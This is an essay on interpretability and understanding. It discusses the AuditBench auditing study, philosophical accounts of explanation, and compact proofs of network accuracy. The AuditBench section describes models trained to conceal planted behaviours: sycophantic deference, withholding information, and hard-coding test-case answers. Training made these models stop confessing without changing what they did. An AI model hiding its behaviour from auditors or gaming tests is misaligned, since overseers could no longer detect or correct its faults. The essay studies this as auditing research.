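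The investigator was an agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation and set that model's general instructions, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of them right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

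Several of the tools only change how the agent questions the model.

- With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue.
- With user sampling, the model writes what a user might say next, instead of the assistant's answer.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside any conversation.
- With Petri, an automated auditing program, the agent can read conversations that the program has already had with the model.

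The first three tools also had assisted versions, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
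| Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools needed access to the model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues also tested two of these, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. A third, the logit lens, shows which words the model would favour if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. The other two steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. One pattern is meant to make the model more honest, and the other makes it more likely to confess.

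These tools helped on one group of models, those for which the researchers had used invented documents and the weaker training against confession. Agents with the five tools succeeded 46.9% of the time on average on these models, compared with 40.2% for agents with chat alone. Steering towards honesty lowered that average, and the other four tools averaged about 51%. But assisted text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. Agents with the five internal tools did between three and four points worse on average than agents with chat alone when the researchers had used the stronger training against confession.

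In one case from the favourable group, the model's responses were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoders, because they revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion.

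This case is weaker evidence than it looks because Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools on 12 of the models, including this one. All 12 had the weaker training against confession. The researchers had never adjusted the tools for the harder models, which may also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of training.

### Why useful evidence doesn't always help

Some tools gave the agent good evidence that it didn't use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. With prefilling, the agent often made the model begin with words the model would probably have produced anyway. The assisted versions did better partly because the agent no longer had to think of good prompts.

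Other tools distracted the agent. When it read the summaries of Petri's conversations, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of these runs it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The agent identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those instead.

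The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model had learned to deal with impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. Sparse autoencoders provided a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

These results support judging interpretability tools by what people or programs can do with them. Someone who read the feature's description next to the correct answer would probably have called the tool a success. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this approach, using measurable "proxy tasks" that stand in for researchers' ultimate goals. Tasks also let researchers compare different kinds of tools with one another and with simply questioning the model. This comparison matters in AuditBench,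 where the most successful tools don't look inside the model.

Researchers who want to reverse-engineer networks completely can object that such results depend on the user as much as on the tool. A more capable agent might have understood the clue about programming. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves expect that the way they package a tool may matter less as agents improve. A discovery about how networks store information may also be valuable years before anyone can use it in an audit, and researchers who need quick success on tasks might never make that discovery. And if investigators can find a planted behaviour by asking enough questions, the task does little to show the value of methods designed for faults that questioning can't reveal.

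This is a good argument against abandoning basic research because of one benchmark, but a weaker argument for using a tool now. If a developer has to audit a model this month, it doesn't help her that a better investigator could have used the tool's output. Mechanists should also be able to say which tasks their explanations will eventually make possible. If someone claimed to have fully reverse-engineered a network but couldn't predict, find or repair anything better than people who had only asked it questions, we would have good reason to doubt the claim.

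AuditBench also tests for fairly shallow knowledge. The agent can succeed by describing the behaviour without knowing what inside the model produces it. In the loan example, this would be like discovering explanation B without knowing whether the network uses a stored list or arithmetic. The agent can also succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones, without knowing which is right. On Hills's account, succeeding in these ways isn't enough for understanding, since the agent may be unable to explain any of the model's answers.

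### Predicting failures and repairing them

A person who understands a model should be able to predict failures that no one has seen yet, as researchers could with CLIP and mislabelled objects. To test this, we could ask an investigator to write 100 inputs she expects the model to get wrong, and then run them. If the model fails on 30 of them, but on only three in 100 ordinary inputs, she has learned something about its weaknesses. We should also compare her with someone who simply chooses difficult inputs, since people often know which cases are hard without knowing anything about the model.

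Repair is more demanding, because it has to fix the fault without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Suppose a court orders the bank to stop refusing people from one of the listed postcodes. The engineers test two repairs on 10,000 applications, of which 50 come from that postcode.

| | Corrected, out of 50 | Other decisions changed, out of 9,950 |
|---|---|---|
| First repair | 50 | 300 |
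| Second repair | 45 | 2 |

The bank needs both numbers to compare the repairs. The first repair corrects more decisions, but a network that accepted everyone would also score 50 on that count. The bank may reasonably prefer the second repair as a starting point.

A successful repair doesn't always require much understanding. The engineers could retrain the network on examples labelled with the correct decisions, and they would only need to know which decisions were wrong. To show that an explanation helped, they would have to compare this repair with one that used the explanation, and find that the explanation let them correct more decisions, change fewer of the others or use fewer examples.

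Developers must also check the repair by observing what the model does in new situations, because asking the model isn't enough. In AuditBench, models trained not to confess their behaviours became much less likely to admit to them but kept behaving the same way. A developer who judged a repair by whether the model still confessed could think she had removed a fault when she had only trained the model not to mention it.

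### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues think planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so success in an auditing game may give developers too much confidence. They trained each model specifically to have one behaviour, and they cite Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that such narrow training makes easily readable changes to a small part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the network.

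How the researchers planted a behaviour affected how well the tools worked. All four versions of a model had the same behaviour, but the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for models trained on invented documents, with the weaker training against confession, to 22.2% for models trained on example conversations, with the stronger training. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 percentage points better.

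Assisted text completion did best on models trained on documents, probably because asking such a model to continue a plain text resembles the way it was trained. The agent may then be reading something close to the training documents, which describe the behaviour outright. This works well in this game, but it may not work on a model that has developed a fault by itself, because that model may never have read a description of the fault.

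Natural faults could be easier to find, because nobody has trained most of them to stay hidden and a fault that affects many answers may show up in ordinary use. But a capable model trying to conceal an aim might hide it better than any of these 56 models do. Since nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like those of future models, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. They also note that almost all their results come from one base model.

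Llama also had some odd behaviours before the researchers planted any. An agent that found one of these would have identified a real fault but received no credit, because the answer key contains only the planted behaviour. Testers could reduce this problem by having people check unexpected findings, but they would lose some of the convenience of a known answer.

Finally, every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows it is looking for one. A developer who audits a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. She needs to know how often an investigator reports a fault in a model that has none, and to measure that, the benchmark would need to include some models with no planted behaviour.

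## Can a false explanation give understanding?

Few explanations that people find easy to use are strictly true of a complex model. A short surrogate gives the wrong output for some inputs, and an attribution may give a feature no credit although it had a small effect. Philosophers who think understanding is factive, meaning that it requires truth, can argue that such explanations give no understanding at all:

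1. A person understands why a model behaves as it does only if her explanation is true.
2. Any explanation simple enough for a person to grasp is false of a complex model.
3. So no explanation she can grasp lets her understand a complex model.

The first premise explains Strevens's judgment that the creationists don't understand the Grand Canyon, however coherent their story is. Most critics of the argument deny this premise, at least in its strict form.

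The second premise has some mathematical support. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that if an AI performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable and completely faithful to its behaviour. Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so the proof uses length instead, and shows that a completely faithful explanation of such an AI can't be short. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves similarly that no set of regulations can pursue unrestricted capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible explanation error all at once.

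Counting shows why short and complete explanations are rare. Suppose a bank asks applicants ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for which sets to accept. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, so fewer than one in 16 million rules has a description that short. But training doesn't pick a rule at random, and the network in the loan example follows one that fits on a page.

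A short explanation can be true even when a complete one would be too long, because omitting details doesn't necessarily make an explanation false. For example, it's true that the networks that detected COVID-19 in X-rays relied partly on the markers for left and right, though this is only a small part of what they did. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* itself recommends explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. The second premise is therefore plausible for explanations that claim to cover everything a complex model does, but much less plausible for those that claim to cover less.

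### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin similarly argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would be the same as the model, and we could use it instead. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case has no reason to trust it or the model.

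Explanation B, the list of refused postcodes, seems to be a counterexample. It matches every decision but isn't the same as the network, since it would also match a network that reached the same decisions in a different way. Rudin could answer that the bank should use the list instead of the network. This is good advice, if only because the bank's managers would have to look at the list and decide whether they could defend it.

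Like Lakkaraju and Bastani, Rudin objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still cite the wrong features. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate might predict the outputs fairly accurately with a rule based on race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

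For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to use models that people can interpret from the start. One of her examples is a model with three rules, which a program called CORELS found in the data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%.

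Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that if an interpretable model predicts less well, we gain accuracy about the model but lose accuracy about the world. He still agrees that developers should prefer interpretable models where performance is similar, as recent results suggest it is for data in tables. Loan applications are data of this kind, so the bank should probably take Rudin's advice whatever we conclude about truth and understanding. The philosophical question matters more where no interpretable model predicts as well.

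### Giving up the truth condition

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez accepts that explanations, as philosophers of science traditionally define them, must be true. He thinks nobody can give such explanations of opaque models, so researchers should instead aim for understanding, which doesn't always require truth.

Páez considers an apparent counterexample from Duncan Pritchard. If Pritchard believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, he doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies that more complicated cases are less obvious. An engineer may use Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but we would hardly say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

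Pritchard is wrong about the cause, but the engineer may be right that a girder was carrying too much weight. The errors in Newton's theory are too small to make a practical difference for bridges. Moderate factivists hold that only the central claims in someone's understanding have to be true. The engineer's central claim is about the girder, so they can accept both verdicts.

Páez also relies on Catherine Elgin, who rejects the truth condition altogether. In her view, scientists understand the world partly through "felicitous falsehoods". A model can be "true enough" for a purpose by being approximately true, by being wrong only in irrelevant respects, or by going wrong only in cases we don't care about. A subway map, for example, is easier to read because it distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, but passengers couldn't use it if it had the wrong stations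 or connections.

The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, is a standard example from physics. Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up negligible space and don't attract one another, and no real molecules are like that. Van der Waals's equation corrects both assumptions:

(*p* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*,

where *a* measures the attraction between the molecules of a particular gas and *b* the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than van der Waals's equation. In a half-litre container, it is about 25% higher. The simpler law is true enough for the first container, but for most purposes not for the second.

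De Regt's account gives a similar result for different reasons. Physicists can understand a gas using a law with false assumptions if they can reason with the law and its results fit the measurements. In the small container the results no longer fit, so the law doesn't give them understanding there, even if they can still reason with it.

Páez gives up the truth condition, but he still requires a surrogate to be as faithful to the model as possible and its makers to be completely open about its limits, since users need to know where it fails. He thinks people who settle for methods that only relate inputs to outputs, such as LIME, are close to trusting the model as they would an oracle.

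Páez's claim that true explanations of opaque models are impossible seems too strong. The researchers who swapped the X-ray markers established a true causal claim about networks whose computations nobody could follow. Páez needs only the weaker claim that true explanations are often unavailable, or too limited for what people want to understand.

### Explanations as idealised models

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends LIME against critics such as Boris Babic and colleagues, who say that explanations produced after the fact are rationalisations and give people only "ersatz understanding". He reconstructs their argument in three steps: the explanation computes a different function from the model's, it sometimes disagrees with the model, and anything with both defects probably gives no significant understanding. He accepts the first two steps but rejects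 the third, because scientific models have the same defects and scientists understand a great deal with them.

An idealisation is a falsehood that someone leaves in a description because it helps. Fleisher lists three benefits and treats them as signs that a falsehood is an idealisation rather than a mistake.

- It simplifies. People can work out LIME's linear equation with pen and paper, but not a deep network.
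- It flags what doesn't matter, which is how Strevens reads the false assumption about forces between gas molecules. Similarly, LIME greys out the parts of a picture that had little effect on the network's answer.
- It focuses attention on one causal pattern, sometimes by leaving out other things that do matter.

His example of the last benefit is a model of vampire bats. A bat may regurgitate blood for another that has failed to find food, and it is puzzling that this behaviour evolved. Biologists explain it with a repeated game between two bats, in which a bat benefits in the long run from returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how bats evolve, but including them would make the pattern of returned favours harder to see. LIME similarly leaves things out by considering only small changes to an application.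 An applicant may find it more useful to know that a slightly higher income would change the decision than to know what would happen if her finances were completely different.

Fleisher admits that simplicity is weak evidence on its own, since anyone can invent a simple falsehood. He also admits that explanation methods often disagree about the same decision and that people can manipulate them, so successful uses may be rare. He claims only that there is no objection in principle. One worry is that we can't know whether an explanation is right about a model we don't understand. Fleisher replies that scientists studying bats or the climate are in the same position, and have to judge their models by how well those models predict and explain.

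Developers are better placed than biologists in one respect, because they can run the network on any input they like. But physicists can see from van der Waals's equation that its corrections shrink as the container grows, so they know when it is safe to ignore them. Someone who receives a LIME explanation usually has no similar way to tell when it is safe to ignore what the explanation leaves out. This difference doesn't refute Fleisher's analogy, but it makes it harder to excuse leaving an explanation unchecked.

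### Explaining enough to judge a decision

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli also finds Rudin's demand for faithful explanations excessive. He is concerned with people who want to know whether a decision about them was justified. He argues that an explanation is often good enough for this purpose if it gives reasons of the kind people give one another, in terms of beliefs and goals, and lets us predict what the system will do. It needn't be complete or describe the computation realistically.

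Part of his case is that we don't expect more detailed explanations of human decisions. If a council bans tall buildings, we ask for the two or three considerations that mattered to most of its members, not for scans of their brains. A network's reasons can be just as easy to judge. If it classified an animal as a wolf because there was snow in the picture, we can see that this was a bad reason without knowing anything about its layers.

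The comparison with people has limits. Putting up with poor explanations from officials, whose brains we can't easily examine, doesn't justify accepting them from a network that we can test as often as we like. Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption is reasonable for a program that scores prisoners' risk, but not for the language models in AuditBench, which were deliberately trained to conceal what they were doing.

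Zerilli himself thinks we sometimes need to look deeper, for instance to repair a malfunction or when an explanation doesn't predict reliably. We may also need to know more when the reason for a decision is puzzling. One system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. Doctors had probably treated these patients more aggressively, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that they needed less care.

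### Is explanation A a useful idealisation?

Explanation A, on which the network refuses people with low incomes, is a bad explanation of a refusal, even though it matches 95% of the decisions in the bank's file. It has Fleisher's three signs: it's simple, it treats everything except income as irrelevant, and it focuses on one pattern. But it leaves out the postcode, which is the only thing that makes a difference, whereas physicists ignore the attraction between molecules when it makes almost no difference.

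The table compares the answers that A supports with what the network does. The first three questions are about a refused applicant with a low income and a listed postcode.

| Question | Answer from explanation A | The network |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network refuse her? | Yes | Refuses |
| Would it refuse her if she earned more and stayed at the same address? | No | Refuses |
| Would it refuse her at an unlisted address on the same income? | Yes | Accepts |
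| Would it refuse low-income applicants from a new district with no listed postcodes? | Yes | Accepts |

If the bank opened a branch in the new district and all the applicants had low incomes, A would be wrong about every one of them.

By Elgin's standard, A may be true enough for an accountant estimating how many people the bank will refuse next month, if the applicants are like those in the file. It isn't true enough for an applicant considering a second job in order to qualify. A moderate factivist would agree about the applicant, because the central claim in an explanation of why the bank refused her is about the cause.

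Fleisher can also reject A, despite the three signs, because he requires an explanation to contain information about causal patterns, which he defines by what would happen if someone intervened. He discusses a bank that tells an applicant her income was too low. If the bank based its decision on something else, he says, it has failed to respect her right to an explanation. So he and Rudin agree about this case, although they disagree about LIME.

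Zerilli treats the race example more generously. He accepts that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if the model used only age and criminal history. But if the explanation predicted the scores accurately, he would still call it valuable, because it would show how closely those features correlate with race. A regulator could value explanation A for the same reason, since it would show her that the network mainly refuses poor people. But she would be relying on the true statement that income and decisions go together in 95 of the 100 cases. Rudin could accept that statement as a summary of the network's decisions, but it becomes deceptive when the bank presents it as the reason for a refusal.

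### Labels and limits

Räz thinks a good explanation has to be both graspable and grounded in facts, and that these requirements are in tension. The full history of an output would be too much for anyone to take in, so we usually have to idealise, and every idealisation gives up some truth. He sees this loss of truth as one of two threats to the objectivity of explanations. The other is that an explanation's success may come to depend entirely on whether a particular person feels she has grasped something. He doesn't think we can completely avoid either threat, but he warns against simplified explanations that are merely graspable. He would rather convey how complex the best available explanation is and how much nobody yet knows.

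At a minimum, he requires people to label idealisations as such. He notes that these labels often disappear when others repeat the explanation. They are also hard to write for lay people, who may be misled if they don't know how the simplified explanation differs from the full one, but overwhelmed if they do. An expert could guide each person through the differences, but that would be expensive.

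A label also has to say what is false about the explanation. Suppose the bank labels explanation A "matches 95% of decisions". The applicant would probably take this to mean that income is the real reason, with a few exceptions. To avoid misleading her, the bank would have to say that income is standing in for her postcode, and if it knew that, it could give her explanation B instead.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) proposes a similar standard, bounded factivity, or "truth within explicitly acknowledged limits and simplifications". Oh applies it to models that scientists train on labelled data to learn about the world, and excludes explanation methods that do no better than random attribution. He also requires researchers to test what they infer from an explanation against empirical evidence.

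Limiting the cases an explanation covers can remove its wrong predictions without correcting its claim about the cause. If we restrict explanation A to the 95 applicants whose income and postcode go together, all its predictions are correct. But it still gives the wrong reason for every refusal among them, because the network would have refused those people at any income.

These critics of strict truth all require more of an explanation than that people find it convincing. Páez wants fidelity and openness about limits, Elgin wants a model to be true enough for its purpose, and Zerilli wants reliable predictions. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that detects fake reviews, gives more weight than any of them to what users make of an explanation. But it also warns against friendly stories that are only weakly connected to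 what the model did, and against faithful accounts that nobody can use.

Zerilli and Fleisher disagree about how an explanation has to be connected to the model. Zerilli is often satisfied if it tracks the model's behaviour, which may be all an accountant at the bank needs. Fleisher also wants it to identify what made the difference, which an applicant needs to know when deciding what to change.

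## Does passing a test prove understanding?

A bank can have a true explanation of its network even if nobody there understands the network. To judge whether someone understands it, we have to rely on signs such as correct predictions, a good explanation or confidence, and each of these can mislead us.

- A clerk has a table that lists every possible application with the network's decision. He predicts every decision correctly.
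- A trainee has memorised an engineer's correct explanation of how the network does arithmetic on the digits of a postcode. He can recite it word for word, but has no idea what would happen if one digit were different.
- A manager is certain that the network refuses people because of their low incomes (explanation A), and he is wrong.

| View of understanding | Clerk | Trainee | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
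| Knowing a correct explanation | No, since the table doesn't say why the network decides as it does | A little according to Khalifa, none according to Strevens | No |
| Knowing the mechanism | No, since other mechanisms would produce the same table | No, unless he sees how the steps lead to the decision | No |
| De Regt's account | No, if all he can do is look up decisions | No, since he can't reason with the explanation | No, once enough decisions go against explanation A |
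| Ability | Partly, since he can predict but not explain or repair | Hardly any | Only for tasks where his mistake makes no difference |

How strongly a sign supports the claim that someone understands depends on how often people show it without understanding. Let *u* be the share of people who understand and show the sign, out of all those who understand, and *n* the corresponding share among those who don't. Then

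odds after seeing the sign = odds before × *u*/*n*.

Suppose half the bank's staff understand the network. If 80% of those who understand it feel sure that they do, and so do 60% of the others, a confident person has a 57% chance of understanding it (odds of 0.8 to 0.6). If 80% of those who understand it pass a test and only 10% of the others do, a person who passes has an 89% chance of understanding it. So a good test is one that people are unlikely to pass without understanding the network.

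### Feeling sure

The manager's certainty is weak evidence of understanding because people often feel they understand things they don't. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and Keil's experiments with devices show an example of it. Trout's work on hindsight and overconfidence suggests where the feeling comes from. Once the manager knows the network refused someone with a low income, the refusal may seem to have been obvious all along, and would seem just as obvious if his explanation were false. Explanations can add to this false confidence, as they apparently did for Hong and Roth's volunteers.

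In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues conclude that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. An engineer who doubts herself may still be able to predict and repair the network. The manager's confidence is also a practical problem, because it gives him no reason to look at the five unusual applicants who would show him his mistake.

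### Reciting an explanation

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* describes a real case like the trainee's. To save time in a logic exam, a fellow graduate student of his memorised an entire proof that a certain logical system is sound, meaning that anything one can derive in it really follows. If he had forgotten even a fairly trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician could have worked out the missing step from the rules of the system and a general idea of how such proofs go. Wilkenfeld adds that his own students, just after cramming for an exam, could probably recite more facts about logic than he could.

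We can detect this kind of learning by asking the trainee questions he hasn't prepared for. Besides what-if questions, Barman and colleagues use what-questions, which ask for information, such as which details of an application the network receives. They also use why-questions, which ask for an explanation, such as why the network refused one applicant and accepted her neighbour. The trainee could answer many what-questions and any why-question that his memorised text covers, but few what-if questions.

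Barman and colleagues would give him some credit for this, because they think understanding comes in degrees and some of it doesn't require reasoning about changes. They recommend why-questions that use unfamiliar comparisons and have hard-to-find answers, so that a good score is unlikely to come from memory.

### Understanding as compression

New questions can't distinguish the clerk from someone who knows the network's rule, because his table already covers every application. The two differ in how much they have to store. Wilkenfeld makes this difference central to understanding. In his view, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. Context determines what kind of information is useful.

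He borrows a measure of length from computer science, the minimum description length. The total length of a description is

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the length of a general hypothesis *H*, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of whatever we must add to recover the data *D* from it.

Suppose applicants answer ten yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether they live at a listed postcode. The clerk's table needs one bit, a yes or no, for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers. Someone who knows that only one question matters needs about 4 bits to say which one, and another to say which answer leads to a refusal. If her rule had exceptions, she could list each in 10 bits. A rule with 20 exceptions would take about 205 bits, compared with 1,024 for the table. The table would be shorter only with more than about 100 exceptions.

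On this account the clerk understands little, although he never makes a mistake. Wilkenfeld considers the objection that the account needs only usefulness and that compression adds nothing. He replies that understanding means being able to apply stored information to new cases, so it matters how much new information a person can get from it.

On this account, people can memorise something and still understand it. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he can also work out any entry by repeated addition. The compression also has to be in a form people can use. A computer might shorten a proof by recording which strings of symbols recur in it, but people couldn't reconstruct the proof from that record, so it wouldn't help them understand the proof.

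Wilkenfeld thinks the main benefit of compression is that it helps us avoid overfitting, or treating random quirks in the data as part of a pattern. This is a good reason to prefer short rules when we have seen only some of the cases, but it doesn't apply to the clerk, who has seen all of them. He is worse off only when something changes. If the bank removes a postcode from the list, for example, he needs a new table, while someone who knows the rule can just cross out the postcode.

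Some networks seem to go from storing answers to finding a rule. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. They compare this stage to rote learning. If training continues, the network's performance on new examples can improve suddenly. Measures of its internal complexity often rise while it memorises and fall just as it begins to generalise.

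### Shorter proofs from better explanations

We can't easily measure how many bits of information an engineer's understanding contains. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured something similar, which is how much an explanation shortens a proof that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small networks, with different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

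Each network has a single attention head, a component that controls how much each number in the input contributes to the output. Gross and colleagues found that the weight the head gives a number is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number, and that the head then copies the weighted numbers. If the input contains 50 and 47, for example, 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47.

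They then wrote programs that calculate a number *b* from a network's weights, with a proof that the network's true accuracy is at least *b*. They approximated the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A proof is better if it is shorter, and also if *b* is closer to the true accuracy.

The simplest program runs the network on every input. Like the clerk's table, it gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation of the network. A shorter proof relies on a mathematical property of networks with this structure. For example, the network must be correct on the input 12, 50, 31, 7 if it is correct on every input that has 50 as its largest number, ends in 7, and contains only 50, 7 and either 12 or 31. So the program can skip all inputs with four different numbers.

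Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the finding that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. Wherever the explanation doesn't exactly describe what the network does, the proof has to assume the worst case.

| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
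| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers we would still have to find by observation to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation has the structure right. Without an explanation, there are about a billion, one for the score of each of the 64 possible answers to each input.

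Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. An explanation therefore scores better on this measure if it shortens the proof or is more accurate. The clerk's table is perfectly accurate, but it scores as badly as possible on length.

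The last two rows of the table show that the result also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Both have about the same number of unexplained dimensions, but a better way of adding up worst cases doubled the guarantee, though it relied on knowing that some parts of the network hardly vary. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or that nobody has yet found a good way to use it. The measure also rates the explanation, not a person. The trainee could run the best of these programs without knowing why it works.

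### Scaling up the proofs

Proofs are hard to scale mainly because they have to allow for small errors all adding up. Suppose an explanation gets ten quantities wrong by 0.1 each, and we don't know in which direction. The total could be wrong by 1, although if the errors were random it would typically be wrong by only about 0.3. In large networks, the gap between the worst case and the typical case can be enormous. Even in these small networks, one attempted simplification gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't build up. If so, some of what makes a network work may be impossible to compress into an explanation. The researchers also admit that their proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the networks.

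Later researchers have used compact proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine mathematical operations, such as ways of rearranging five objects. Its explanation of these networks allowed shorter proofs of better guarantees than earlier ones did. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proved how one layer does its part of an addition task, which earlier explanations had left open. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it.

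These are still small networks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the key difficulty with larger ones is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues aim for more limited guarantees. They try to prove that an observation about a network's attention on one input holds for all inputs within a certain distance of it. Such a proof would not establish the network's overall accuracy, but it would show whether the finding depends on the exact input examined.

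In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross's project, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller networks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC's researchers said they had failed to fully understand one with 432 parameters.

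*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk about these networks, proposes a more modest target. Researchers should be able to estimate a network's average error by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples, at least as accurately as they could by testing it on random examples with the same amount of computing power. Random sampling is a strong baseline. If a network is right 90% of the time, 10,000 random examples will typically give its accuracy to within about 0.3 percentage points. Sampling also requires no understanding of the network, so beating it is some evidence that an explanation has captured how the network works. *Low probability estimation*, another talk on ARC's work, describes a conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can always match random sampling. Hilton says that even this modest target can be surprisingly hard to reach.

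### When a program does the interpreting

If people can't fully understand a network with 432 parameters, they may have to rely on AI models for much of the work of understanding larger ones. In AuditBench, for example, a language model searched for hidden behaviours in other models. When a model finds such a behaviour, it isn't obvious who understands the audited model. Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* distinguishes three candidates: a person who uses AI as a tool, a team that includes an AI, and the AI itself.

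Barman and colleagues think we should judge a machine's understanding the way we judge a person's, by exams and exercises, without inspecting the brain. They propose scoring people, machines and people assisted by machines on the same what-, why- and what-if questions. De Regt was still working on a common measure when Middlebrooks interviewed him for *Does AI understand what it produces?* in November 2025.

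A machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, often called Blockhead, is a problem for this proposal because it holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. If it stored the right answer to every question about the bank's network, including why- and what-if questions, it would get full marks. Barman and colleagues advise testers to keep the answers off the internet, which suggests that they too care where a machine gets its answers. They could reply that a machine that has only memorised the test will fail on other questions, but Block's machine would have those answers stored as well.

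A machine that stores every answer is impossible to build for most subjects. A table for inputs of 20 numbers instead of four would need 64²⁰ entries, or about 10³⁶. So a machine that does well on a large set of new questions can't have stored all the answers, though it might still have used a shortcut.

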